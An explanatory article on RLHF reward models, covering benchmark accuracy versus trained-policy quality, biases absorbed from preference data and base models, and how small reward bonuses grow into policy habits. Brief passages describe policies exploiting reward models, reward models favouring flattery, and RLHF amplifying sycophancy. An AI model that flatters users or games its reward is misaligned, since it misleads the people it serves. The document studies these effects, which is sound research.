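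Whether 72% accuracy is good depends on how often annotators agree with each other, which for InstructGPT was about 73% of the time. If the annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, 84% of them would prefer the more popular answer, and a perfect predictor would score 84%. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, a perfect predictor would score only 73%. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the reward model is close to the highest possible accuracy or well below it.

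Human choices remain hard to predict, even with newer and much larger models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) tested 20 existing and newly trained models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as LLM judges, on PPE-Preference, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. All of them scored between 60% and 70%.

Other benchmarks measure something different. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used one and presented it as a way to understand the "opaque technologies used for alignment". Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These questions cover facts, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming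 a colour of the rainbow, and penalises reward models that strongly prefer one right answer over another, such as red over green.

The best reward model that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 84.1%. It scores 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following exact instructions. In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), it still ranks first among learned reward models on this benchmark. Malik and colleagues chose to test correctness because they consider preferences too subjective, so the 84.1% doesn't show that the model predicts people's choices better than the models that scored 60–70% on PPE-Preference. They also used language models to check many of the factual answers, so on those questions the benchmark measures agreement with those models' judgments of correctness.

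### From accuracy to a better policy

Developers care about these scores mainly because a more accurate reward model should produce a better policy. Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra questioned this assumption in 2023, calling the problem "objective mismatch". The reward model learns to predict preferences, the policy learns to raise the score, and people judge the policy by its usefulness. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance after RLHF.

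Malik and colleagues found that a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance better for some uses than for others. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen answers (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A strong correlation is fairly easy to get here, because picking the best of 16 existing answers is much like the benchmark's own task of picking the best of four.

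Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, and found only a weak correlation between benchmark score and policy quality. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy because they were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on a different kind of prompt. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF, and advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe rather than the model itself.

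Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out a rationale before naming the better answer. The models' accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. They then used each model to train the same 8-billion-weight policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

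They think this happened because RRM-32B was more often right by luck. In one of their illustrations, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a reward model correctly picks the kinder of two replies but gives its bullet points as the reason. On PPE-Preference, 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with an unsound rationale, against 37% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of kind replies. This explanation fits the result, but the evidence for it rests largely on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference rationales and judged whether the models' rationales matched them. A written rationale also may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Whether or not the explanation is right, the collapse shows that accuracy can fail to reflect a difference that matters greatly in training.

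Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that RewardBench scores track the quality of reward models overall, but that a higher score doesn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. Those results depended more on how easily the policy could exploit the reward model.

Part of the problem is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows mathematically that some mistakes are harmless and a few help. If a reward model scores a bad answer slightly too high but still below average, training will generally keep steering the policy away from it. If it scores a mediocre answer too low, it may keep the policy from settling on that answer when a better but rarer one exists.

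Shang and colleagues also prove that mistakes about very unlikely answers have little effect over a limited amount of training. The longer training runs, the rarer an answer must be at the start for the proof to apply. The earlier example, in which a stock phrase spreads from one answer in 10,000 to 69% of them, doesn't contradict this because it describes the best possible policy, not one produced by limited training. The same flaw can therefore be harmless in a short run and serious in a long one, even though the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

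Shang and colleagues used these results to design measures that weight each mistake by how much it is expected to harm a given policy. In tests on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark, which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicts policy quality much better than other benchmarks do.

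## Biases learned from the preference data

A developer building a preference dataset chooses who judges the answers, what instructions they get, which prompts to use and which answers to compare. Each choice affects what the reward model learns. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) examines the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its comparisons from Reddit. The judges are forum readers who vote without instructions, and the comment with more upvotes is treated as the preferred answer. On a legal-advice forum, readers may upvote a comment for its wit or confidence as well as its legal soundness, and a reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward all three.

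### How a reward model picks up an accidental correlate

Suppose the longer answer wins 65% of the comparisons in a dataset. A reward model given only which answer was longer would learn to give that answer a bonus of log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62 points, by the same calculation as in the ibuprofen example.

A reward model can learn to favor longer answers even if annotators don't care about length. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time. If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in 75% of pairs, annotators prefer the longer answer in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs. A reward model that could judge accuracy perfectly would learn a bonus of log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, for accuracy and no bonus for length.

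Real reward models judge accuracy imperfectly. If a model identifies the more accurate answer four times out of five, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, the best fit gives 0.65 points to the answer it judges more accurate and 0.47 to the longer one. Most of the length bonus remains because length still helps predict accuracy when the model misjudges it. The model would also give this bonus to an answer padded with empty sentences.

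The size of the reward model's bonus for longer answers depends on the developer's choices. The bonus would vanish if the longer answer were the more accurate one in only half the pairs. A developer could shrink it by including more questions that need a one-line reply, or by sampling long answers that are wrong. Telling annotators to reward thoroughness would increase it.

### What Anthropic's data taught one reward model

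In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a reward model learned from the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. They used 160,800 pairs and two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three other datasets, and the later one on those three and Anthropic's.

They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the data were meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence or a positive tone, which a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted the equation

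score = constant for the prompt + b1 × feature 1 + b2 × feature 2 + … + error.

Each b is what they call a feature imprint. It estimates how many more points an answer gets for having the feature, compared with an answer to the same prompt that has the same other labels. The preprint, *SEAL* (2024), lists the imprints in full, and these are some of them:

| Feature of the answer | Imprint before Anthropic's data | Imprint after |
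|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The training mostly had the intended effect. Harmlessness lowered the reward before training, but afterward it raised the reward more than any other feature did. Eloquence still raised the reward three quarters as much as helpfulness did. The imprint of eloquence was larger before the training on Anthropic's data than after it, though someone who had only the finished model might blame that data for the bias.

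The negative imprint of coherence is odd because the comparisons favour coherence overall. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 87% of the preferred answers coherent and only 80% of the rejected ones. The reward model may have learned something the labels don't support. Alternatively, since coherent answers also tend to be helpful, the regression may have attributed their advantage to helpfulness. Because the two features overlap, the regression can't show which explanation is right.

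Revel and colleagues also checked the reward model against its own training labels. It matched the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version, but it got 8% of pairs wrong that the earlier version had got right.

On 73% of these pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either answer. Where its labels did favour one, they matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Revel and colleagues think this is partly because the human choices are noisy, which fits Bai's finding that Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers. It's also possible that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias and make the same mistakes.

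Revel and colleagues had another language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs, telling it to change the vocabulary and grammar but not the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. When rewording made the preferred answer less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected answer rose by 10–13%.

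This effect is small, and it depends on how GPT-4 Turbo labeled positive tone. When Revel's team had two other language models label a sample, the labels for harmlessness and coherence largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but those for tone and eloquence were sometimes completely uncorrelated with its labels. The imprints of harmlessness and coherence are therefore better supported than those of tone and eloquence.

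### Biases in the labels and biases the model adds

A reward model may reproduce a preference already in its training labels, or strengthen it. One can tell which by comparing the labels with the model's choices, and then seeing what people choose when only the feature in question changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user.

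For each feature, the study used 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to add the feature, for instance by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The study compared these two rewritten versions so that any other changes GPT-4o tends to make would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference.

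One study tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. That would justify a bonus of about 0.64 points if list formatting were the model's only input. When only one answer used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, which would justify a bonus of only 0.18 points.

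Human judges liked lists. When formatting was the main difference between two answers, their choices favored the list about as often as the reward models' did, and the two differed on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. Answers with jargon did slightly better in the training data, but people liked jargon less when it was the main difference between the answers. In the training data, jargon may have accompanied real merits, as length accompanied accuracy in the earlier example.

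Averaged over the five features, the presence of more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices. So the reward models generally favoured features that people mildly disliked. However, these tests covered only single questions in English, and flattery in particular may work differently over a long conversation.

A win rate also counts narrow wins the same as wide ones. If adding a list raised every answer's reward by a hundredth of a point, answers with lists would win every comparison with otherwise equal answers, but the bias would hardly affect training.

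### Prefixes and dialect

Kumar and colleagues measured how often a reward model prefers answers with a given feature and whether that feature can outweigh an answer's content. They put short phrases such as "I am a woman" in front of otherwise identical answers. A reward model built from Llama 2 7B and trained on the legal-advice votes preferred the answer beginning "I am a woman" to the one without the phrase in 98.8% of cases, and to the one beginning "I am a man" in about 90%.

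They then added the phrase only to the worse of two different answers. The reward model's accuracy fell from 79% to 61%, so the phrase often outweighed whatever made the other answer better. Unlike the reward models described so far, these read both answers together. The effect could be larger or smaller in a model that scores each answer separately.

The bias seems to come from the data. Before training, the base models had different preferences when prompted to choose. For example, Flan-T5-Large preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit votes, the models' preferences became much more alike, and all of them favoured "I am a woman". Models trained on Anthropic's data preferred having no such phrase to having either "I am a woman" or "I am a man". Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers in Anthropic's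 data are machine-written, so a human self-description looks out of place.

Adding copies of each comparison to the training data, with random phrases attached and the original label unchanged, reduced the effect. This taught the reward model that the phrases don't predict which answer is better, and its accuracy barely fell. Training with phrases about gender also reduced the effect of phrases about race, but by less than training with phrases about race did.

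A dataset can also cause a bias by leaving something out. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They consider its scarcity in preference datasets a plausible partial explanation for the bias they found.

"Rejected Dialects" used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 non-code RewardBench comparisons into African American Language. Every reward model was less accurate on the translated text, by 1–7 percentage points and 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Given the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly preferred a refusal. Given the translated version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as 1234.

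All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to answers translated into African American Language than to the originals, and the differences ranged from moderate to large. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models significantly favoured mainstream American English, while nine favoured African American Language. These human-written texts came mostly from Twitter and had no prompts, so they were unusual input for a reward model. The translations used rules for spelling out the dialect's pronunciation, and speakers of the dialect rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The lower scores for translated answers may therefore be partly a response to awkward text rather than to the dialect. The evidence for lower accuracy has the same weakness because it comes from the same translations.

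### Tracing a bias to its source

The most direct way to find out whether certain comparisons caused a bias is to retrain the reward model without them. This is expensive, and a developer must first suspect particular comparisons.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They ask how a score would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −(gradient of the score) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss).

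A gradient lists how much a quantity changes when each weight changes a little. The matrix H describes how the weights' effects on the training loss interact. Even for the reward model in *SEAL*, which has 435 million weights, H would have about 190 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The result is a list of comparisons that a person can read, ranked by how much each one raised or lowered the score.

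Ranking training examples by their influence on a bias works best when a few examples are responsible. If a reward model rewards a stock phrase because it appeared in 40 preferred answers, those 40 should rank near the top. A length bias is usually spread over the whole dataset. Suppose the longer answer won 6,500 of 10,000 comparisons. In the simplest model, deleting 100 of those wins would lower the bonus for length only from 0.62 to 0.60. To remove the bonus, the developer would have to reverse 1,500 labels, most of which might be sensible choices by annotators who wanted accuracy.

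Describing the dataset in words is more useful for such a bias. A language model can label each answer for a list of features, as GPT-4 Turbo did for Revel and colleagues, or it can propose the features itself by comparing preferred and rejected answers. One can then count how often answers with each feature are preferred.

Counting features one at a time can still miss their combined effects. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on the same Anthropic data. On ROC-AUC, a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, none of the models reached 0.74 from the text alone. Adding four readable features (length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and whether the answer is a refusal) raised the best result to 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect alone, but their combinations influenced what the models learned. For instance,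 a count of how often refusals win would mix refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of harmless ones.

Sometimes describing a bias doesn't reveal its cause. In 2024, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements matched by topic. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* reports that all three existing open reward models they tried gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The lean was strongest on topics such as climate change, but on taxes the models favored the right-leaning statements.

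The left lean could have come from annotators' politics, so Fulay's team trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of facts and base models of three sizes. Before training, they removed the political content found in an audit, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. The reward models still leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and base model.

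Fulay and colleagues then tested whether style explained the political lean. False statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negations, for example. They trained a much simpler model that took only short sequences of words as input. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of machine-generated facts, so style may explain the lean there, but its results on the other three datasets had no clear relation to the reward models' lean. They did not settle where the lean comes from. One possible source is what the base model learned about politics from its original training text, which a search of the preference data would not reveal.

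### Tastes and artefacts

One could object that many of these biases are simply what people like. If readers prefer lists, a reward model that favours lists is working as intended, and a developer who removes that preference is imposing their own taste.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases by adding comparisons in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did. Disagreement about flattering answers also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%.

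The first test is whether people still choose the feature when nothing else changes. By this test, the preference for lists looks like a taste and the preference for jargon looks like an artefact. The preference for "I am a woman" in front of legal advice is presumably an artefact too, though Kumar and colleagues assumed, without asking people, that they would ignore the phrase.

A preference for lists should also depend on the kind of prompt. Someone who likes a numbered list of exercise benefits probably doesn't want one in a letter of condolence. If the reward model gives lists the same bonus in both cases, it has learned a cruder preference than people have, even if its average bonus for lists matches theirs. Testing this requires human judgments for each kind of prompt.

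Flattery is harder to classify. The human judges chose the flattering version about half the time, so at least some people liked it or didn't mind it. They might choose differently if they had time to check the facts, like the annotators in the ibuprofen example. If so, they would have a real preference for flattery but not want a chatbot to satisfy it, and a developer would have good reason to remove the flattery.

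All 17 reward models in the dialect study favoured replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Some users may want such replies, although the pattern looks like bias. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer would have to ask users which they prefer. But users' preference for mainstream English replies wouldn't excuse a reward model that favours giving out a partner's PIN because the question lacks a verb.

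## Biases inherited from the base model

The left lean that Fulay and colleagues found could have come from the base model, because a reward model is already a trained language model before its developer trains it on comparisons. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a common way to build a reward model, starting from a language model already fine-tuned to answer questions.

Preference datasets are small compared with the data used in pretraining, a model's initial training on text. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) uses several common preference datasets, including one of 20,000 question-answer pairs and Anthropic's, which has over 160,000 comparisons. Even at 1,000 tokens per comparison, Anthropic's data would come to about 160 million tokens, whereas pretraining typically uses trillions.

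*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed as an open question how different base models influence reward models. Few reward models were public at the time, so outsiders had little to study.

### Scoring every possible token

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. A reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary includes word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code, and has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma. The scores rank every possible one-token answer, so researchers don't have to guess which ones to test.

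They did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. The models' average scores ranged from about −30 to 17. Since the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, they compared how the models ranked the tokens instead.

One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, and "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder" (a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own) nearly as high. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code.

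Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where users choose between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Each model scored more than 7,000 of the site's items. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the site's users agreed about 65% of the time. The users aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures, so their disagreement with the models doesn't prove the models wrong.

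The disagreement between reward models is harder to excuse, because developers often treat models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Two others ranked "Sports bra" and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" (a book title) first. Both were built on Llama 3, and they placed 17th and 20th on the RewardBench leaderboard. RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it can easily miss such differences.

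### Framing, identity groups and common words

The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the question was about the best thing ever, most of the reward models gave scores that varied more among positive words than among negative ones. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models individually. People similarly pay more attention to good features when choosing an option and to bad features when rejecting one.

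Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may be poor at telling bad answers apart because annotators are asked which answer is better, never which is worse. In line with this, the models' rankings matched those of EloEverything's users less closely for the users' bottom 100 items than for their top 100. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. The models' scores for "best" and "worst" were also not simple opposites, since evasive answers such as "depends" scored well for both.

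Names of minority groups were among the lowest-scoring answers. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the term's average rank across the reward models was about 6,591st. The Llama-based model that put "freedom" first gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score of any token. A separate search of the Gemma-based model for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens found "Jews" both for the question about the greatest thing ever and for the one about the worst. The low scores can't simply mean that the model classes the group as bad, because a bad thing should score well as an answer to the question about the worst thing.

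Christian and colleagues think harmlessness training is a likely reason that reward models give low scores to the names of minority groups. These names often appear in offensive answers, which annotators reject, so a reward model can learn to penalise the names themselves. Poor documentation of the training data made this hard to verify. But when the researchers looked at the Gemma language models' own probabilities for the same questions, taboo words weren't concentrated at the bottom of the ranking as they were in the reward models. This is informal evidence that the penalty comes from the preference data and not from the base model.

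A preference for common words is a more plausible example of an inherited bias. All ten reward models tended to score more frequent English words higher as answers to a question about the best thing ever, and seven did so for a question about the worst. Pretraining teaches a language model to give common words high probabilities, and some of that preference may carry over into the reward scores. But positive words are also more common in English. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect remained significant in only two models for the "best" question, though it appeared in eight for the "worst" question.

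### Llama, Gemma and the base model's own preferences

The ten reward models differed in size, developer and training data as well as base model, so it is difficult to say what caused the differences between them. On its own, base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. Once Christian and colleagues also considered RewardBench rank, base model added little, and its effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. However, three of the four Gemma-based models were also the three highest of the ten on RewardBench, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of base model from that of RewardBench rank.

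In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" words, such as "success" and "capability", which concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

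Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to the "best" questions, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions. The two families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random result from the family with the higher average would exceed a random result from the other about 61% of the time.

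The difference also appears at the top of the rankings, which should matter most in training. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with about 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so they favour agency only relative to Gemma-based models.

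A second word list, covering moral concepts, gave less consistent results. For the "best" questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness relatively high, while Gemma-based models did so for words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family also ranked the words higher for the "worst" questions, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral view. The reversal for agency and communion makes this explanation less likely for those concepts.

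To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that two small language models, a Gemma and a Llama, gave to the agency and communion nouns as answers. The same split appeared in both the pretrained versions and the versions fine-tuned to answer questions, so it predated the companies' fine-tuning.

They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The basic quantity is log q − log p, where p is the probability that Gemma gives a token and q is the probability that Llama gives it. However, the largest values often belong to tokens that neither model would ever produce. To prevent this, they weighted each difference by the token's average probability:

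score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a million. The unweighted difference in log probability is 13.8. A word with a probability of 0.2 under Gemma and 0.6 under Llama has a difference of only 1.1. With the weighting, the junk token scores about 0.000007 and the word about 0.44.

To check the weighted score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Comparing the copy with the original using this score recovered the ten words.

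For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens. A pair of asterisks used for formatting scored lowest, with "Love" just above it. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion weights. The gap generally grew with model size, so the difference isn't limited to small models.

### The same comparisons on different base models

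Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same training settings and comparisons so that only the base model differed. They saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps.

In the run on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the two reward models' word rankings started far apart and moved closer together. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. But the rankings levelled off about a third of the way through training, before the gap had fully closed.

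They repeated the experiment with subsets of a different dataset, Unified Feedback, and later with a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B from Alibaba. They also tested two existing reward models that another team had trained on a much larger dataset.

| Base models compared | Comparisons used in training | Difference in agency and communion rankings after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | About 77,000, from Skywork | Smaller than at the start, but still present |
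| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000, from Unified Feedback | Largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 106,000, from Unified Feedback | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with a different training method | Over 630,000 from a mixture of datasets, plus Skywork | Large |

The number of comparisons mattered more than which dataset they came from. About 100,000 were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between Qwen and the other two, which seemed to grow slightly in the Skywork run. Qwen's reward model favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did.

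The developers of the models trained on over 630,000 comparisons kept the language model's original output layer and added a term to the training loss that preserved its ability to generate text. This may also have preserved the base model's preferences, a possibility that Christian and colleagues mention but didn't test by training otherwise identical models without the extra term. These models therefore don't show that large datasets are ineffective at reducing inherited biases.

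The controlled runs are still the best evidence that a base model can influence a reward model's values, because reward models trained on the same comparisons gave different scores. How large or lasting the influence is in general remains uncertain, because the models were small and each combination of base model and dataset had only one reward model. The runs also measured only agency and communion. The results make pretraining a plausible source of the political lean that Fulay's team found, but Christian and colleagues didn't measure politics.

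One-word answers are also a narrow test. A reward model's ranking of single words might be a poor guide to how it would score 300 words of advice on leaving a job that discuss both freedom and family. The 2025 study also searched for longer high-scoring answers and found similar themes, but it used only one reward model for that search. Many of the results were ungrammatical, and one of the highest-scoring included the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

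### Base models and trained policies

Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in the behaviour of language models trained on these reward models, but they did not train any policies on the reward models. They inferred the effect from the highest-scoring tokens, since training would tend to make a policy produce these more often. The prediction is reasonable, but the policy's behaviour would also depend on the reference policy, the prompts and the KL penalty.

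Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained policies using all eight combinations of starting model (Qwen or Llama), feedback dataset (Anthropic's comparisons or UltraFeedback) and training method (DPO or PPO). UltraFeedback is machine-made and emphasises truthfulness and following instructions.

Murthy and colleagues tested the policies on situations that call for tact. In one, somebody asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The policy picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers assumed that the value of a reply is a weighted sum of three things: how informative it is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. They estimated the three weights from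 the policy's choices.

With both datasets and both training methods, the Qwen policies gave more weight to being informative than the Llama policies did, and less to how they came across. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on being informative, while training on Anthropic's data increased the weight on the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, but the difference between Qwen and Llama remained at the end.

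This shows that the policy's base model matters, but not whether the reward model's base does. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, and the DPO runs had no separate reward model. The balance between honesty and kindness that the policies projected ended up about the same in all four PPO runs, whereas under DPO the Qwen policies projected a much more informative speaker than the Llama ones. The shared reward model might have made the PPO policies more alike. Testing whether the reward model's base matters would require training the same policy on reward models that differ only in their base.

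A base model can also influence a policy through both the reference policy and the reward model if the developer builds the reward model from the same model family as the policy, as Malik and colleagues recommend. Suppose a reference policy makes "love" three times as likely as "freedom", and a reward model built from the same base scores "love" half a point higher. With a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.5, the optimal policy makes "love" about eight times as likely as "freedom". The KL penalty does not protect against this bias, because it keeps the policy close to a reference policy that already favors "love".

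### What an auditor would miss in the preference data

The two Skywork reward models that Christian and colleagues trained used the same comparisons and the same annotator instructions, yet one ranks agency words higher than the other does. An auditor given all of the comparisons and instructions could not use them to explain this difference.

The tracing methods used on preference data wouldn't necessarily reveal that a preference came from the base model. Influence functions rank comparisons even if the preference was mostly there before the model was trained on them. An auditor could then blame the top-ranked comparisons for a preference that those comparisons only slightly strengthened.

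The auditor would at least need to know which base model the developer used, and ideally have access to its weights. They could then check whether the base model's probabilities show the same preference, as Christian and colleagues did with Gemma and Llama. A stronger test would be to start from a different base model and train a second reward model on the same comparisons. If the preference changes, the comparisons alone didn't determine it. If it stays the same, the comparisons may be responsible, or both base models may have learned it from similar pretraining text.

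## How a reward model's errors reach the policy

Whether a bias in a reward model's scores becomes a noticeable habit in the policy depends on the size of the bias in points, on the KL penalty coefficient beta, and on how often the reference policy already shows the habit.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The stock phrase in the earlier example earned 2 points, but a much smaller bonus can also create a habit. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model gives one a 0.5-point bonus for opening with "Let's dive in". It then predicts that annotators will prefer that answer 62% of the time. A developer who noticed such a mild preference might well ignore it.

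Suppose also that the reference policy uses the tic in 10% of its answers, which makes the odds of the tic 1 to 9, or about 0.11. If the answers don't differ in any other way, the formula for the best policy gives

new odds = old odds × exp(bonus / beta).

The policy therefore uses the tic in 23% of its answers with a beta of 0.5, and in 94% with a beta of 0.1.

| Beta | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers with the tic |
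|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |

The reward model's 62% is a prediction about a single choice between two answers, and training doesn't necessarily make the policy use the tic at that rate. The policy's rate would be 62% if beta were 1 and the reference policy used the tic half the time.

The policy's advice on tax or cooking stays as good as it was, but far more of it begins with "Let's dive in". A test of whether the advice is correct wouldn't reveal the change.

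A tic can also spread when the reward model gives it no bonus at all. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which policies learn to agree with users. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward across the base policy's answers. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is

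share with the feature × share without it × difference in average score.

For the tic, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.045. When beta is large, dividing this by beta gives a rough estimate of the change. At a beta of 1, the estimate is a rise from 10% to 14.5%, close to the exact 15.5%.

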